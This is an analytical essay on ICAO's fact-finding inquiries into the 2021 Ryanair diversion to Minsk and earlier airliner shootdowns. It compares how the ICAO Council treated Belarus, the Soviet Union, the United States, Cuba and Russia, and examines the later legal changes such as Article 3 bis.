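Emergency crews waited at stand 37 while the aircraft went to stand 1. Passengers left in groups of five so that dogs could check their bags beside the aircraft, and getting everyone off took more than half an hour. The airport cancelled the distress signal at 10:47, while people were still on board and before the search had begun. Interior ministry specialists searched the cabin for 18 minutes, starting at 12:04, and the captain thought they had missed areas that a normal search would cover.

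Belarus had explanations for some of this. It said, for example, that the dogs could not handle larger groups and that its rules allowed the distress signal to end once the aircraft had parked without visible damage. Poorly trained staff might also have made these mistakes during a real threat. But the handling suggests that the people in charge were not very worried about an explosion.

### Records that Belarus did not provide

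Belarus had an easy way to defend its account. Server logs showing an email at 09:25 and telephone records showing calls at 09:27 and 09:28 would have supported its timeline and cast serious doubt on any witness who contradicted it. ICAO asked for these and other records.

| Record | Reason Belarus gave for not providing it |
|---|---|
| Original email files, with metadata | The mailbox kept messages for seven days and then overwrote them |
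| Email server logs | They were no longer available after a set period |
| Times and lengths of mobile phone calls | The constitution and telecommunications law protect private communications |
| Video from stand 1 and the terminal | Too much time had passed |
| Video and audio of the five passengers at immigration | The archive kept video for 30 days |
| Interview with the controller | He had not returned from summer leave, and his employer could not find him |

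The seven-day limit is a poor explanation for the missing emails. ICAO's investigators saw saved copies during their visit in late August, three months after the mailbox should have overwritten the originals. When they later asked for the files, the aviation department said they no longer existed. Belarus had opened a criminal investigation on the day of the diversion, and the ICAO Council ordered its inquiry four days later. Neither retention period had run out by then, and a competent police force would have secured both the mailbox and the video.

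Belarusian officials gave the ICAO team a documentary-style film that used short extracts from the footage it had asked for, so someone had kept some of the video. ICAO said it had received no satisfactory explanation of why the recordings had not been preserved while investigations were still open.

The privacy argument is more reasonable, since many countries restrict access to phone records. But ICAO wanted only the times and lengths of a few calls that the officials involved had already described, and those officials could presumably have consented. For immigration, Belarus did provide database entries showing when the five passengers had been registered.

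### The lost cockpit recording

Ryanair lost evidence too. Its Polish subsidiary's manual required the captain to preserve the cockpit voice recording after any emergency declaration by pulling a circuit breaker to cut the recorder's power. The pilots discussed this after parking in Minsk and consulted the manager responsible for flight operations, who told them to leave the breaker alone, so the recorder kept running and recorded over their conversation.

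The airline told ICAO that the aircraft had no malfunction, the crew had used normal procedures and the airline had still not seen the email. Only approved maintenance staff could have reset the breaker, and none were available in Minsk, so preserving the tape would have complicated the onward flight. These are reasons of convenience, but the manual required preservation unless a manager decided otherwise.

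The headset channels had no audio from before the final approach to Minsk. A separate cockpit microphone recorded the whole event, but it picked up little of what the pilots said because they spoke quietly into their headsets. ICAO therefore could not fully confirm how they reached their decision.

Radio Belarus' *Belarus resolutely disagrees with findings of ICAO report on Ryanair incident* quoted a Belarusian diplomat who asked why the pilots had destroyed the recordings. According to ICAO's evidence, a manager on the ground made that choice. Losing the recordings also matters less than losing the Belarusian records, because the pilots gave interviews and their radio conversation with Minsk survives. ICAO had nothing comparable from the Belarusian side until the controller came forward.

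### From the January report to the July report

The first version of the report, which ICAO (2022) released to its member states on 17 January 2022, already contained most of the material on the emails. Charter97's *ICAO Releases Fact-Finding Report On Ryanair Plane Hijacking By Lukashenka In Minsk*, drawing on a copy seen by the newspaper Novaya Gazeta, described the six emails and the inconsistency over when Minsk had received the one sent to it. IntelliNews noted that Belarus's only evidence for the earlier time was a screenshot. According to Travel Weekly, the investigators could not corroborate the call from the airport to the control centre or work out how controllers had known about the other airports.

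In December 2021 the Polish government announced that its Internal Security Agency had an account and materials from someone who had been in the control room. The Council discussed the first report on 31 January 2022 and asked the team to continue. The investigators met American officials on 13 April and Polish officials on 27–29 April. On 2 June, with help from US authorities, they interviewed the missing controller by video.

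| Question | January 2022 | July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Did Minsk airport receive a threat at 09:25? | Not verified | Still not verified |
| Did the airport then telephone the control centre? | Not corroborated | Still not corroborated, and at odds with the controller's account |
| How did controllers know about the other airports? | Not established | An unidentified man in the control room apparently told them |
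| Did fighters intercept the aircraft? | No | No |
| Who was responsible? | Not identified | People with the authority to enter the control centre, none of them named |

The first report had not cleared Belarus. It had left open where the control room got its information, and the second offered an answer. Both found that no fighter had intercepted the airliner, which was the finding Russia liked best. Russia's representative nevertheless told the Security Council that the second version was "totally in contradiction" with the first, according to the United Nations summary. Another Russian diplomat, Buyakevich (2022), called the second version's conclusions "frankly bewildering" in *On the forced landing of Ryanair flight FR4978 in Minsk*.

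### The controller's testimony

The controller told ICAO that at about 06:50 to 07:00 the director general of Belaeronavigatsia, the state company that runs Belarusian air traffic control, came into the control room with a man the controller did not know. He presumed the man was from the KGB, the Belarusian state security service. The two spoke to the duty supervisor. At about 07:10 the supervisor told the controller and a colleague that a Ryanair aircraft with a bomb on board would arrive from Ukraine and should land in Minsk. The aircraft was still on the ground in Athens. When the controller suggested informing L'viv, the supervisor said there was no need to tell anyone.

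The controller expected someone to destroy the official recordings, so he used his smartphone to record the control room while he handled the flight. ICAO printed a transcript in Russian and English. The supervisor rehearsed the English wording with the controller before the first warning, and afterward urged him to keep going so that things would move faster.

When the pilots asked where the threat had come from, the supervisor asked the unknown man, who said that it had come by email and then that the airport had passed it on. According to the Belarusian account, the supervisor had taken the airport's call only about five minutes earlier, so he should have been able to answer the pilots himself. The unknown man also supplied the statement about a mass mailing to all airports and the colour code. When the controller translated the pilots' question about the code, the man answered, "let it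 be red". The controller said he had chosen the words "they say" to let the pilots know that other people were dictating his replies.

The man also reported to someone by telephone during the flight. At one point he said the crew might be stalling. According to the controller, he left once he knew the pilots had agreed to land. The controller later recognised him in passengers' videos of the disembarkation. The missing footage from stand 1 might have helped confirm that identification.

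A second recording is of a meeting at Belaeronavigatsia's headquarters on 1 June 2021. The deputy general director asked the controller and the supervisor to correct their written statements, saying the changes were minor and would bring the times closer to the radio record. Correcting the times could have been innocent, but he also told the supervisor to remove a reference to the service telephone and write that the news had reached him "by means of mobile communication". This change mattered because control centres routinely record their service lines, while mobile calls leave only phone records, which Belarus later withheld. At the end of the meeting, he told the controller to keep the original date on the altered statement.

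ICAO thought the deputy director might also have meant deleting recordings when he said he would ask technicians to "remove it all". This is weaker evidence, because the Russian verb can also mean copying material off a system.

### Duress and authenticity

At the ICAO Assembly in 2022, one delegation objected that nobody had shown that the controller testified without duress or that his recording was authentic. Rybakov (2022) set out Belarus's case more fully in a letter to the UN, *Letter dated 25 October 2022 from the Permanent Representative of Belarus*. He called the recording "a fraud and a fake" and complained that ICAO had relied on an anonymous source, had not had the recording examined or the voices identified, and had not gone back to Belarus for a response. In January 2022, TASS had quoted a Belarusian investigator as saying that a recording already released showed signs of editing.

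Some of this criticism is fair. ICAO's report describes no forensic examination of the audio files and no comparison of voices, although the controller's voice was on the official radio recording. The investigators could have played the audio to the supervisor and asked him to explain it, but their later meetings were with Poland and the United States, and ICAO recorded no further questions to Belarus. In 1993, ICAO had checked the Flight 007 tapes for tampering and let the governments involved watch the read-out.

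ICAO did not rule out duress either. The controller had left his country and was speaking with the help of the US authorities, who were by then prosecuting Belarusian officials partly on his evidence. In the interview, he also retracted his written statement from 2021, which had supported the official version. Rybakov claimed that the team had not taken this statement into account, but ICAO discussed it and reported why the controller had withdrawn it. He had written and then corrected the statement for his employer in Minsk, where he had at least as much reason to be afraid.

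The recording can be tested against evidence that the controller did not supply. ICAO found that the radio exchanges on it matched the ordinary transcript. That rules out a crude fabrication, but a forger could have added voices to genuine radio traffic. The other records are more helpful:

- The Swiss email records leave the 09:30:49 warning without the source that Belarus claimed for it.
- The Ukrainian transcript suggests that the control room was preparing for this flight before the airport's supposed call.
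- The radio transcript has the controller passing on information about other airports that he had no ordinary way of knowing, and attributing the red code to "they".

Even if the controller had never spoken, Belarus would have had a lot to explain, though these records don't prove that a particular man sat beside him. The controller's account explains all of the records, whereas the official version requires a missing email, a well-timed radio test and a lucky guess.

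The conversation at 07:10 is less certain. The recording ICAO relied on begins when the aircraft arrived, more than two hours later, so the claim that officials planned the diversion before take-off depends on the controller's memory and honesty. So does his belief that the man worked for the KGB.

### Findings in Belarus's favour

A Belarusian MiG-29 took off at 10:04, about 17 minutes after the airliner's crew had announced the diversion, and was 55 kilometres away when the airliner landed. The crew neither saw it nor heard from it. Many early reports wrongly said that a fighter had forced the airliner down, and AINonline's *ICAO Report on Ryanair Diversion to Minsk Is Missing Key Facts* (2022) repeated this even after ICAO's first report. The fighter that a passenger filmed was a Lithuanian aircraft escorting the evening flight to Vilnius.

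ICAO also identified no breach of two articles of the Chicago Convention that several states had raised. Article 3 bis(b) covers a state's rights and duties when it requires a civil aircraft to land. ICAO did not explain its reasoning, but the article is probably a poor fit because the controller recommended Minsk and never ordered the crew to land there. Article 22 is about avoiding unnecessary delays, and ICAO found no undue delay in preparing the aircraft to leave after the searches.

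The diversion also did not fit the 1970 Hague Convention, the main treaty against hijacking, because the convention requires an offender on board. A later protocol drops this condition, but few of the states involved had joined it. ICAO accepted that landing in Minsk could have been a "tenable option" if Minsk really had received an email at 09:25.

Belarus also blamed the captain. Rybakov pointed out that Vilnius was about 90 kilometres away when the crew decided, and Minsk about 180. He argued that Ryanair's manual required a landing at the nearest suitable airport, but left out the rest of the rule, "as directed by ATC or the National Authorities". Minsk was the only airport the authorities had recommended, and the pilots had just heard that the bomb would explode over Vilnius. ICAO found that the pilots had followed their red-code procedures. It thought the controller should ideally have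 given them information about all the suitable airports.

Belarus had a stronger complaint against Switzerland. It told the UN that the Swiss had never answered its requests for information about the email account, although Lithuania had received the records. ICAO urged states to answer such requests but did not name those that had not.

### How far the team went on responsibility

ICAO's investigators concluded that the threat was deliberately false. They noted that knowingly passing on false information that endangers an aircraft in flight is an offence under the 1971 Montreal Convention, a treaty on crimes against civil aviation. They were careful about saying who had committed it, writing that "it appears that individuals with sufficient authority to enter the Minsk ACC" (the control centre) "participated or were involved" in giving the crew the false information.

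In a later passage, the team stated without qualification that the control centre had passed on the threat because "an unidentified individual who had been given access to the Minsk ACC" had told it to. This finding depends heavily on the controller's evidence, so the team should have attached the same caution to it.

The team did not accuse the Belarusian government itself. It wrote that any state using civil aviation for purposes inconsistent with the Chicago Convention's aims would breach Article 4, but it did not say that Belarus had done so. ICAO (2022) announced in July, however, that the Council had condemned the government for an act of unlawful interference. The team mentioned that American prosecutors had charged four Belarusian officials, but it did not adopt their accusations. It never established who the man in the control room was, whom he was phoning or who had sent the emails.

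## What the Council did with the reports, and whether it treated states alike

In July 2022 the ICAO Council condemned the government of Belarus, although ICAO's investigators never identified the man in the Minsk control room. The Council could do this because an investigation report does not bind it. The investigators establish what they can, and the governments on the Council then negotiate what ICAO will say about it.

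### From staff report to Council decision

The Secretary General submits a finished report to the Council as a restricted working paper. The Council debates it, usually with the states most closely involved present, and may send it to the Air Navigation Commission for technical review before deciding. It did so after the 1983 and 1988 inquiries, and each review delayed the final decision by about three months. Members then circulate draft resolutions. The President tends to look for wording that everyone can accept, and if he can't find any, the Council votes.

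The Council can endorse a report, which makes the report's conclusions ICAO's own, or it can just note or consider it. Augustin found that the Council had not explicitly endorsed any of the five reports it received between 1973 and 1996. He thought this made their legal status doubtful. Only the Council has the power to investigate, so a report it has not adopted is arguably not an official ICAO report. This objection is mostly formal, because the Council had ordered the inquiries and received the results. But the lack of endorsement also matters in practice, because a government that dislikes a finding can dismiss it as the opinion of a few officials.

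| Decision | Accused state | The Council's words about the act | What it did with the report | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March 1984 | Soviet Union | "Condemns the use of armed force which resulted in the destruction" of Flight 007 | Considered it | 20–2, nine abstentions |
| 17 March 1989 | United States | "Deeply deplores the tragic incident", which it calls accidental | Noted it | Adopted with reservations from four states |
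| 14 June 1993 | Soviet Union, with Russia answering for it | No condemnation, only sympathy for the families | Considered it and declared the inquiry complete | Unanimous |
| 27 June 1996 | Cuba | "Reaffirms its condemnation of the use of weapons against civil aircraft" | Noted it and sent it to the UN Security Council | Consensus |
| 18 July 2022 | Belarus | Condemns the government for "an act of unlawful interference" | Relied on its facts and reported Belarus to the Assembly | ICAO announced no count; Russia objected |

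### Condemnation in 1984, regret in 1989

When the Council returned to Flight 007 in early 1984, it had draft resolutions from the United States and the Soviet Union. Nigeria wanted to wait another session in case more evidence arrived. The Soviet representative said that deciding on "mere assumptions" before the investigations were complete would be "legal nihilism". The American representative replied that the Soviet Union had already had six months to supply evidence and was unlikely to supply any now. The Soviet Union was in fact concealing that it had salvaged the flight recorders.

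The Council adopted the American draft with a small change. It acknowledged that investigators had not established why the airliner strayed, but added that they had found no sign that the crew did it deliberately. It therefore adopted one finding without endorsing the whole report. The Council condemned the use of force without saying who had used it, but named the Soviet Union when deploring the refusal to help the investigators.

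The two sides swapped arguments after the loss of Iran Air 655. In December 1988 Czechoslovakia, a Soviet ally, said the Council had more evidence than in earlier cases and should act at once. The United States wanted the Air Navigation Commission to review the report first. According to ICAO, Iran wanted the Council to condemn the shootdown, recognise it as an international crime, hold the United States responsible and call for compensation. It also wanted an end to threats against civil aircraft in the region and an appeal for foreign forces to leave the Gulf.

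The Council granted none of this. In March 1989 the President tried for several days to find a text that all members would accept, but failed. Nine states, most of them American allies, then proposed a resolution that described the shootdown as an accident. The Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia moved to add a condemnation. Their amendment was fairly mild, because it also accepted that the events had been accidental and that the crew had misidentified the aircraft.

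Britain, speaking for the nine sponsors, questioned whether it was reasonable to condemn an accident after the country involved had acknowledged its mistakes and acted to prevent another. The American representative said that the captain had believed he was defending his ship, and pointed to his government's cooperation with ICAO and its offer of compensation. He argued that condemnation would lose its meaning if the Council condemned every shootdown regardless of the circumstances. Kenya replied that the Council had condemned a similar act before and would lose credibility if it now gave way to politics.

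The Council voted the amendment down. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Cuba and China recorded their reservations, and the resolution passed. It mentions an American warship only to identify the event. The Council endorsed only the Air Navigation Commission's conclusions on the safety recommendations.

### How the Council agreed in 1993

The second report on Flight 007 was much better than the first, but the governments involved still disputed parts of it. Russia rejected the finding that Soviet forces had not made exhaustive efforts to identify the airliner. South Korea thought the investigators had been "too conclusive" in blaming the crew and wanted the Council to condemn the attack again.

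UKREP ICAO's *Fact Finding Investigation into Shooting Down of Korean Airlines Boeing 747* (1993), a telegram that Britain's mission to ICAO sent to London that night, explains how the Council got around this. That morning, the British had convened an informal meeting of a group they called the "Friendly Twelve", plus South Korea, to work out who objected to what. All four governments most closely involved would accept the report's factual account and analysis. The difficulties were with the conclusions and recommendations, and Russia and South Korea objected to different ones.

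In the closed session that afternoon, Britain proposed that the Council make clear that it was not endorsing the conclusions, arguing that they were partly subjective and went beyond the Council's request to establish facts. Other members agreed. The resulting text, ICAO's *Resolution Adopted by the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1993), says only that the Council had considered the report. It thanks the governments and the investigators, urges states to ratify a ban on using weapons against civil aircraft, and lifts the restriction on the report.

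The British proposal made agreement possible because it left the report unaltered and each government free to disagree with it. If the Council had endorsed the conclusions, Russia would have had to accept a finding against the Soviet military or vote against an inquiry it had asked for. South Korea had no vote, but it would have faced an official ICAO position that its airline's crew was at fault, which could have helped the families suing the airline. Rewriting the conclusions to satisfy either government would have damaged the investigators' independence.

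Britain also wanted the public to know that the Council had not endorsed the conclusions. Evans (1993) told London in the same telegram that he had insisted that ICAO's press release and staff make this clear. Others could draw their own conclusions from the facts.

The distinction between facts and conclusions was partly a diplomatic convenience. Some conclusions were matters of judgement, such as whether Soviet efforts to identify the aircraft had been "exhaustive". But another was that the airliner had held a constant magnetic heading for five hours, which investigators had read from the flight data recorder. The Council declined to endorse this finding either, although nobody had a serious reason to doubt it.

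### Cuba, 1996

On 24 February 1996 three light aircraft belonging to Brothers to the Rescue took off from Florida. The group's volunteer pilots, mostly Cuban exiles, were based in Miami and searched the sea for people fleeing Cuba on rafts. Cuban MiG-29 fighters shot down two of the aircraft six minutes apart, killing four people. The third, flown by the group's leader, returned to the United States. The previous July he had flown low over Havana in the same aircraft, which dropped leaflets. The next day the Cuban government announced that it might shoot down intruders.

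The main factual dispute was where the two aircraft had been. Cuba said they were in its airspace, and the United States said they were over international waters. Each government gave ICAO radar data, but ICAO could not reconcile the two sets. It relied instead on the cruise ship *Majesty of the Seas*, whose crew and passengers had seen the attack. ICAO used the ship's recorded positions to estimate that the fighters had destroyed the aircraft about 9 and 10 nautical miles outside Cuban airspace. It acknowledged that it had nothing to corroborate the ship's position.

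The US government's recording of Cuban military radio also included several transmissions that were missing from the Cuban government's recording, all of them about vessels near the shootdown. ICAO found no technical explanation for the difference. Someone had probably edited one of the recordings, and Cuba had the clearer motive, because references to ships could help place the attack outside Cuban airspace.

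ICAO's other findings were also mostly bad for Cuba. Its forces had not tried to contact the aircraft by radio, guide them away or make them land, and they had not followed Cuba's own published interception procedures.

When the Council discussed the report in June, the United States asked it to condemn Cuba's actions in the strongest possible terms. Cuba said the report distorted the data and called the American representatives its "co-authors". China, India, Nigeria and others thought the report unbalanced or doubted its estimate of the location. Britain and Japan said the location didn't matter much, because a state may not shoot down unarmed civil aircraft even in its own airspace. Their argument is convincing on the use of weapons, but the location affects whether Cuba could claim it was responding to a violation of its sovereignty at that moment.

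The Council adopted by consensus a resolution that partly supported each side. It recalled that Cuban military aircraft had destroyed the two planes and repeated its general condemnation of using weapons against civil aircraft. It also reaffirmed that states must prevent the misuse of civil aircraft on their registers, which Augustin read as an implicit criticism of the United States.

A month later, the UN Security Council went further than the ICAO Council. In Resolution 1067 it endorsed the ICAO report's conclusions, called the shootdown unlawful and named the Cuban air force as responsible. Both bodies had the same report from ICAO's staff, so the evidence alone can't explain why the ICAO Council was unwilling to adopt its findings.

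### From an unidentified man to senior officials

In 2022 the Council was less cautious than it had been in 1993. The Ryanair team had named nobody. It had referred to an unidentified man and, qualified by "it appears", to people who had the authority to enter the control centre. According to ICAO's report to the Assembly, the Council said that senior officials of the government "had knowingly participated or were involved". The Council kept the team's verbs, but it dropped "it appears", added "knowingly" and described the people with authority to enter the control centre as senior officials.

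According to ICAO (2022), the Council found in the same decision that senior Belarusian officials had ordered that the threat be passed to the crew, and it condemned the actions of the government as a whole. Russia's representative strongly objected to identifying Belarus as the source.

The evidence for this included the controller's testimony and recording, the pressure on staff to change their statements, and the authorities' failure to produce some records. It is hard to think of anyone outside the Belarusian state who could have arranged all of this.

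But it is less clear that the officials were senior. The main evidence that a senior figure was involved before the flight is the controller's memory that the head of the state air traffic company had visited the control room, and his recording does not cover that visit. The Council said it based its determination on facts the team had established, but it had actually drawn an inference from those facts. The inference was probably correct, but the Council did not publish its reasoning, so Belarus could point to a real gap between the report and the decision.

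The Council had a legal reason to want a finding about the government's role. According to ICAO papers that Augustin cites, Article 4, which bans using civil aviation for purposes inconsistent with the convention's aims, covers only the acts of states. If rogue individuals had invented the bomb threat, they might have committed a crime under the Montreal Convention, but Belarus would not have breached Article 4.

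The same papers also say that the drafters of Article 4 wanted to stop states from using civil aviation to threaten other countries' security, and that the article does not deal with other unlawful uses of aircraft. Diverting an airliner to arrest a passenger does not closely match what the drafters wanted to prevent. But the article's wording is broad enough to cover it, and member states can agree on a wider reading than the drafters intended.

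### Article 54(k) and the Assembly

Article 54(k) requires the Council to report a breach of the convention to the Assembly if a state fails to take appropriate action within a reasonable time after being notified of it. The report is meant to put the matter before all of ICAO's members, and the article doesn't provide for a penalty.

The Council decided to make this report on 18 July 2022, the same day it found the breach. The Assembly opened on 27 September, so Belarus had about ten weeks to respond, but the Council's announcement did not say what it expected Belarus to do in that time. Belarus could have prosecuted the people involved or produced the missing evidence, but since it denied the whole account, a longer period would probably have changed nothing. Still, the Council treated a condition of Article 54(k) as a formality.

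A large majority of the delegations that spoke supported the Council's proposed resolution, and a few opposed it. Some opponents called the investigators biased or said a technical organisation should stay out of politics. The Assembly adopted the text as Resolution A41-1, endorsing the Council's determination and calling the diversion a "flagrant and serious violation" of Article 4. It condemned the government's actions, deplored its failure to respond and urgently called on it to take appropriate action. The Assembly also asked the Council to keep the matter under review.

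Belarus had brought two papers of its own to the Assembly, complaining that other states' sanctions breached the convention and that the countries where its aircraft were designed were withholding safety information. Neither paper won a clear majority in a show of hands. The same committee held a secret ballot on a separate resolution against Russia, for violating Ukraine's airspace and re-registering leased foreign aircraft, and supported it by 82 votes to 15 with 27 abstentions. About a third of those voting did not support the resolution, even though many governments were angry with Russia at the time.

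### Whether the Council was consistent

Iran thought the Council had protected the United States. The Los Angeles Times reported that after the March 1989 decision, Iran's prime minister, Hussein Moussavi, said that "the law of the jungle rules in the international organizations". He believed these organizations would have pursued the matter if the victims had been American.

The Libyan airliner case gives his complaint some support. Augustin noticed that Israel's defence in 1973 was very similar to the American one in 1988. Both governments expressed sorrow, called the shootdown a mistake, promised voluntary compensation and helped ICAO's investigators. Yet the Assembly condemned Israel by name before the inquiry had started. Israel's observer complained that "the judge passed sentence and then proceeded to hear witnesses". In June 1973 the Council "strongly" condemned Israel and added a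 reference to an Israeli attack on Beirut's airport nearly five years earlier, which was not on the agenda.

In 2022 the states that defended Belarus asked why ICAO had not investigated the landing of the Bolivian president's aircraft, or the 2016 case in which an aircraft of the Belarusian airline Belavia landed in Kyiv and the authorities arrested a passenger. The Bolivian case involved a state aircraft, which is a good legal answer, but it will not satisfy anyone who thinks the governments involved behaved as badly as Belarus.

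It doesn't work for the Belavia flight, because that was a civil airliner. ICAO's account of the debate records no answer about that flight. One possible answer is that Belarus, or any other member, could have asked for an inquiry under Article 55(e) at the time. Another is that making an aircraft land to arrest a passenger is different from lying to its crew about a bomb, which could lead them into a dangerous decision. An investigation would have shown whether anything similar happened in 2016. Without one, the comparison suggests that ICAO looks into such events only when enough governments are interested, but it does not weaken the evidence against Belarus.

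The American representative argued in 1989 that the Council's wording should depend on the facts of each case, and Augustin agreed. Otherwise the Council would respond to every shootdown automatically. It is harder to tell whether the facts explain the wording the Council chose.

Intent explains much of the contrast between the Council's treatment of Belarus and its treatment of the United States. Somebody in Minsk deliberately deceived an airliner's crew, while the crew of the Vincennes shot down an airliner by mistake. It is reasonable to condemn deception more strongly, even though nobody died in Minsk and 290 people died over the Strait of Hormuz.

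The facts explain less of the contrast between the Soviet Union and the United States. The Soviet government obstructed the inquiry and the American government mostly helped, so the Soviet Union deserved the extra criticism for refusing to cooperate. But in 1984 the Council also condemned the attack itself, although ICAO's investigators had already concluded that Soviet forces mistook the airliner for an intelligence aircraft. The Council called the American case an error in identification but did not describe the Soviet one that way. ICAO did not receive the recordings of Soviet commanders discussing whether the airliner might be a passenger aircraft until 1993, and by then the Council no longer wanted to condemn anyone.

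The Council's treatment of Cuba is the hardest to explain on the facts. Cuba had not misidentified the aircraft, and ICAO found that they were outside Cuban airspace and that Cuba had skipped the interception procedures. On those grounds its action was at least as serious as those in the other cases, but the Council's final resolution was milder than the one in 1984. Cuba did have a real grievance about earlier flights, and Augustin thought many members blamed the United States for not controlling the exile group. He also suspected some American allies were annoyed about the Helms-Burton Act, a new American law that penalised foreigners who dealt in property Cuba had confiscated. His evidence for that motive is circumstantial, but it fits the lack of sympathy he found in the debate.

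Augustin concluded that politics had influenced the decisions perhaps more than technical factors had. He did not regard this as a criticism of ICAO, because Council members represent governments. Even so, it means readers can't use the strength of the Council's language to judge how badly a state behaved; the reports are a better guide.

### Judging a dispute under Article 84

The Chicago Convention has a separate procedure for deciding whether a state has broken it. Under Article 84, if states disagree about the convention's meaning or application and cannot settle the dispute by negotiation, any of them can ask the Council to decide. The parties submit written arguments and speak at hearings, but they cannot vote on the decision. The losing side can appeal to the International Court of Justice or an arbitral tribunal.

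None of these protections applied to the decision on Belarus. The Council found a serious breach of the convention after a fact-finding inquiry, and ICAO reads the convention as giving Belarus no appeal to the court in that situation, although Belarus could have started its own Article 84 case. A fact-finding inquiry is better suited to establishing what happened than to ruling on whether a government broke the convention.

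States have seldom used Article 84. By 1992, the Council had considered only three disputes under it, according to ICAO. One explanation Augustin cites is that governments doubt whether a political body can judge impartially. They have some reason to doubt it, since in 1971, during a case between Pakistan and India, several Council representatives asked to postpone a vote so that they could get instructions from their capitals.

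The Council first decided a case between states on its merits in 2025. A surface-to-air missile had destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people aboard. Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia in March 2022. On 12 May 2025, ICAO announced that the Council had found their claims well founded in fact and law. The Council found that Russia had breached Article 3 bis, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. It issued its formal decision, with reasons, on 30 June.

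ICAO had not carried out its own fact-finding investigation into Flight MH17. The Council relied on reports by the Dutch Safety Board and the Joint Investigation Team, a criminal inquiry run by several countries (Foysal 2025, *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction*). The Netherlands, one of the two states suing Russia, had helped prepare both, which is an obvious weakness but doesn't mean the reports are wrong. Government.nl's *Statement by the Joint Investigation Team Member States* (2026) notes that the European Court of Human Rights also found Russia responsible in 2025. Russia gave up a chance to challenge the evidence by staying away from the final phase of the ICAO case.

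Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice on 18 September 2025. According to the American Society of International Law, Russia disputes the Council's standard of proof, its handling of evidence and its attribution of the attack to Russia. Russia's main argument is that the Council had no jurisdiction, because under Article 89 the convention does not affect states' "freedom of action" in war.

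The Council had read Article 89 more narrowly. It said that military operations do not violate Article 3 bis if they comply with international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict (quoted in Pezzano, 2026, *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*). On that reading, a war does not excuse every attack on an airliner. Pezzano argues that a state that starts a war illegally should not be able to use Article 89 to escape its obligations. But he accepts that this would be difficult to apply here, because no authoritative body has determined that Russia was the aggressor in eastern Ukraine in 2014.

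If the court accepts Russia's argument, Article 84 will be of little use in the situations where armed forces are most likely to shoot down an airliner. The appeal will also test how closely the court checks the Council's work. Earlier appeals were about preliminary objections, and the Council had given no reasons that the court could examine. Foysal expects the court to review both law and facts this time, while perhaps deferring to the Council on how reliable the reports are. In a 2020 case, the court said procedural faults did not require it to annul a legally correct Council decision. That ruling may weaken some of Russia's complaints.

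The appeal was still pending in November 2026. ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026), a report from a Russian state news agency, quotes foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova as saying that the case had reached the merits stage and that the Council's decision was frozen. Article 86 of the convention does suspend such decisions during an appeal. Zakharova accused the Council of "legal nihilism", the phrase the Soviet representative had used in 1984. In 2025 the foreign ministry had complained that the Council refused Russia's proposal for a full international investigation. This was a marked change from 1983, when the Soviet Union turned ICAO's investigators away. The complaint still has some merit, because an inquiry by ICAO's own staff would have given the Council evidence that did not come from one of the parties.

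## What changed after the inquiries

The ICAO Council can condemn a government, but the practical effects of an inquiry depend mostly on what other governments, courts and rule-makers do with it. A good deal happened after each of the three cases, but much of it had started before ICAO's investigators reported, so the order of events is weak evidence that an inquiry caused anything. A later decision that relied on ICAO's findings, or a step that ICAO itself started because of them, would be stronger evidence.

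| Development | Link to the inquiry | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3 *bis*, 1984 | Weak | It required only the knowledge that a fighter had shot down an airliner |
| Interception rules, 1986 | Moderate | They dealt with the same problem, but the Council had approved technical studies before the investigators started |
| Manual on military activities, 1990 | Fairly strong | It covered the subject of seven of ICAO's eight recommendations |
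| Iran–US settlement, 1996 | Weak | The United States had offered to pay before ICAO reported |
| Sanctions on Belarus, 2021 | None at first | Governments imposed them before ICAO reported |
| American, Polish and Lithuanian criminal cases | Weak | Prosecutors gathered their own evidence, and some of it went to ICAO |
| UN Security Council briefing, 2022 | Strong | The President of ICAO's Council presented the inquiry's results |

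### Article 3 *bis*

The best-known change is an amendment to the Chicago Convention called Article 3 *bis*. Under paragraph (a), states must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, and interceptions must not endanger the people on board. Paragraph (b) lets a state order a civil aircraft to land if it is flying over the state's territory without permission, or if the state has reasonable grounds to think it is being used for purposes inconsistent with the convention's aims. Paragraph (c) requires civil aircraft to obey such orders, and paragraph (d) requires states to prohibit the deliberate misuse of aircraft on their registers.

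The ICAO Assembly adopted the amendment on 10 May 1984, about five months after the first report on Flight 007. That report was incomplete, but the amendment did not depend on the missing evidence, because the ban in paragraph (a) applies whatever the reason for an aircraft's presence. The Soviet Union's September 1983 admission that it had intercepted the aircraft gave the Assembly enough basis to act.

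Acting early had an advantage, since governments were still angry and the missing evidence took another nine years to arrive. But it meant that the Assembly acted without the recordings that Russia released in 1993, which showed that Soviet commanders had attacked without resolving their doubts about the target. Article 3 *bis* does not specify how sure a state must be of an aircraft's identity before it fires. If the Assembly had heard the recordings, it might have added such a rule.

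Augustin called the amendment ICAO's main legal achievement in this area but found parts of it ambiguous. One difficulty is that paragraph (a) preserves states' rights under the UN Charter, including self-defence, which the United States claimed in 1988. Augustin also disputed the common view that the article only wrote down existing customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. If he is right, it matters a great deal whether a state has ratified the amendment.

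Ratification was slow, and the amendment did not enter into force until 1 October 1998, the day Guinea deposited its ratification, according to ICAO's *Protocol relating to an amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation*. It was therefore not in force when the United States shot down Flight 655 or when Cuba shot down two light aircraft in 1996.

The Council appealed to states to ratify when it ordered the Iran Air inquiry in July 1988, and ICAO records that it repeated the appeal that December and the following March. The dates on the list of parties give a rough test of whether the appeals worked. Ten states ratified in the year before the first appeal and four in the year after it. Ratifications also fell around the time of the 1993 report on Flight 007, from six in the year before the Council's resolution to four in the year after. Parliaments can take years to approve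 a treaty, so the appeals may have had a delayed effect, but the list contains no clear sign of one.

The Soviet Union ratified in August 1990, before it admitted holding the flight recorders. Belarus followed in 1996, Israel in 1997 and Cuba in September 1998, three days before the article took effect. The United States is not on the list, making it the only state accused in one of these inquiries that has not ratified. *Protocol relating to an amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation*, in the Dutch government's treaty database, adds Zambia, which joined in May 2026 and brought the total to 165.

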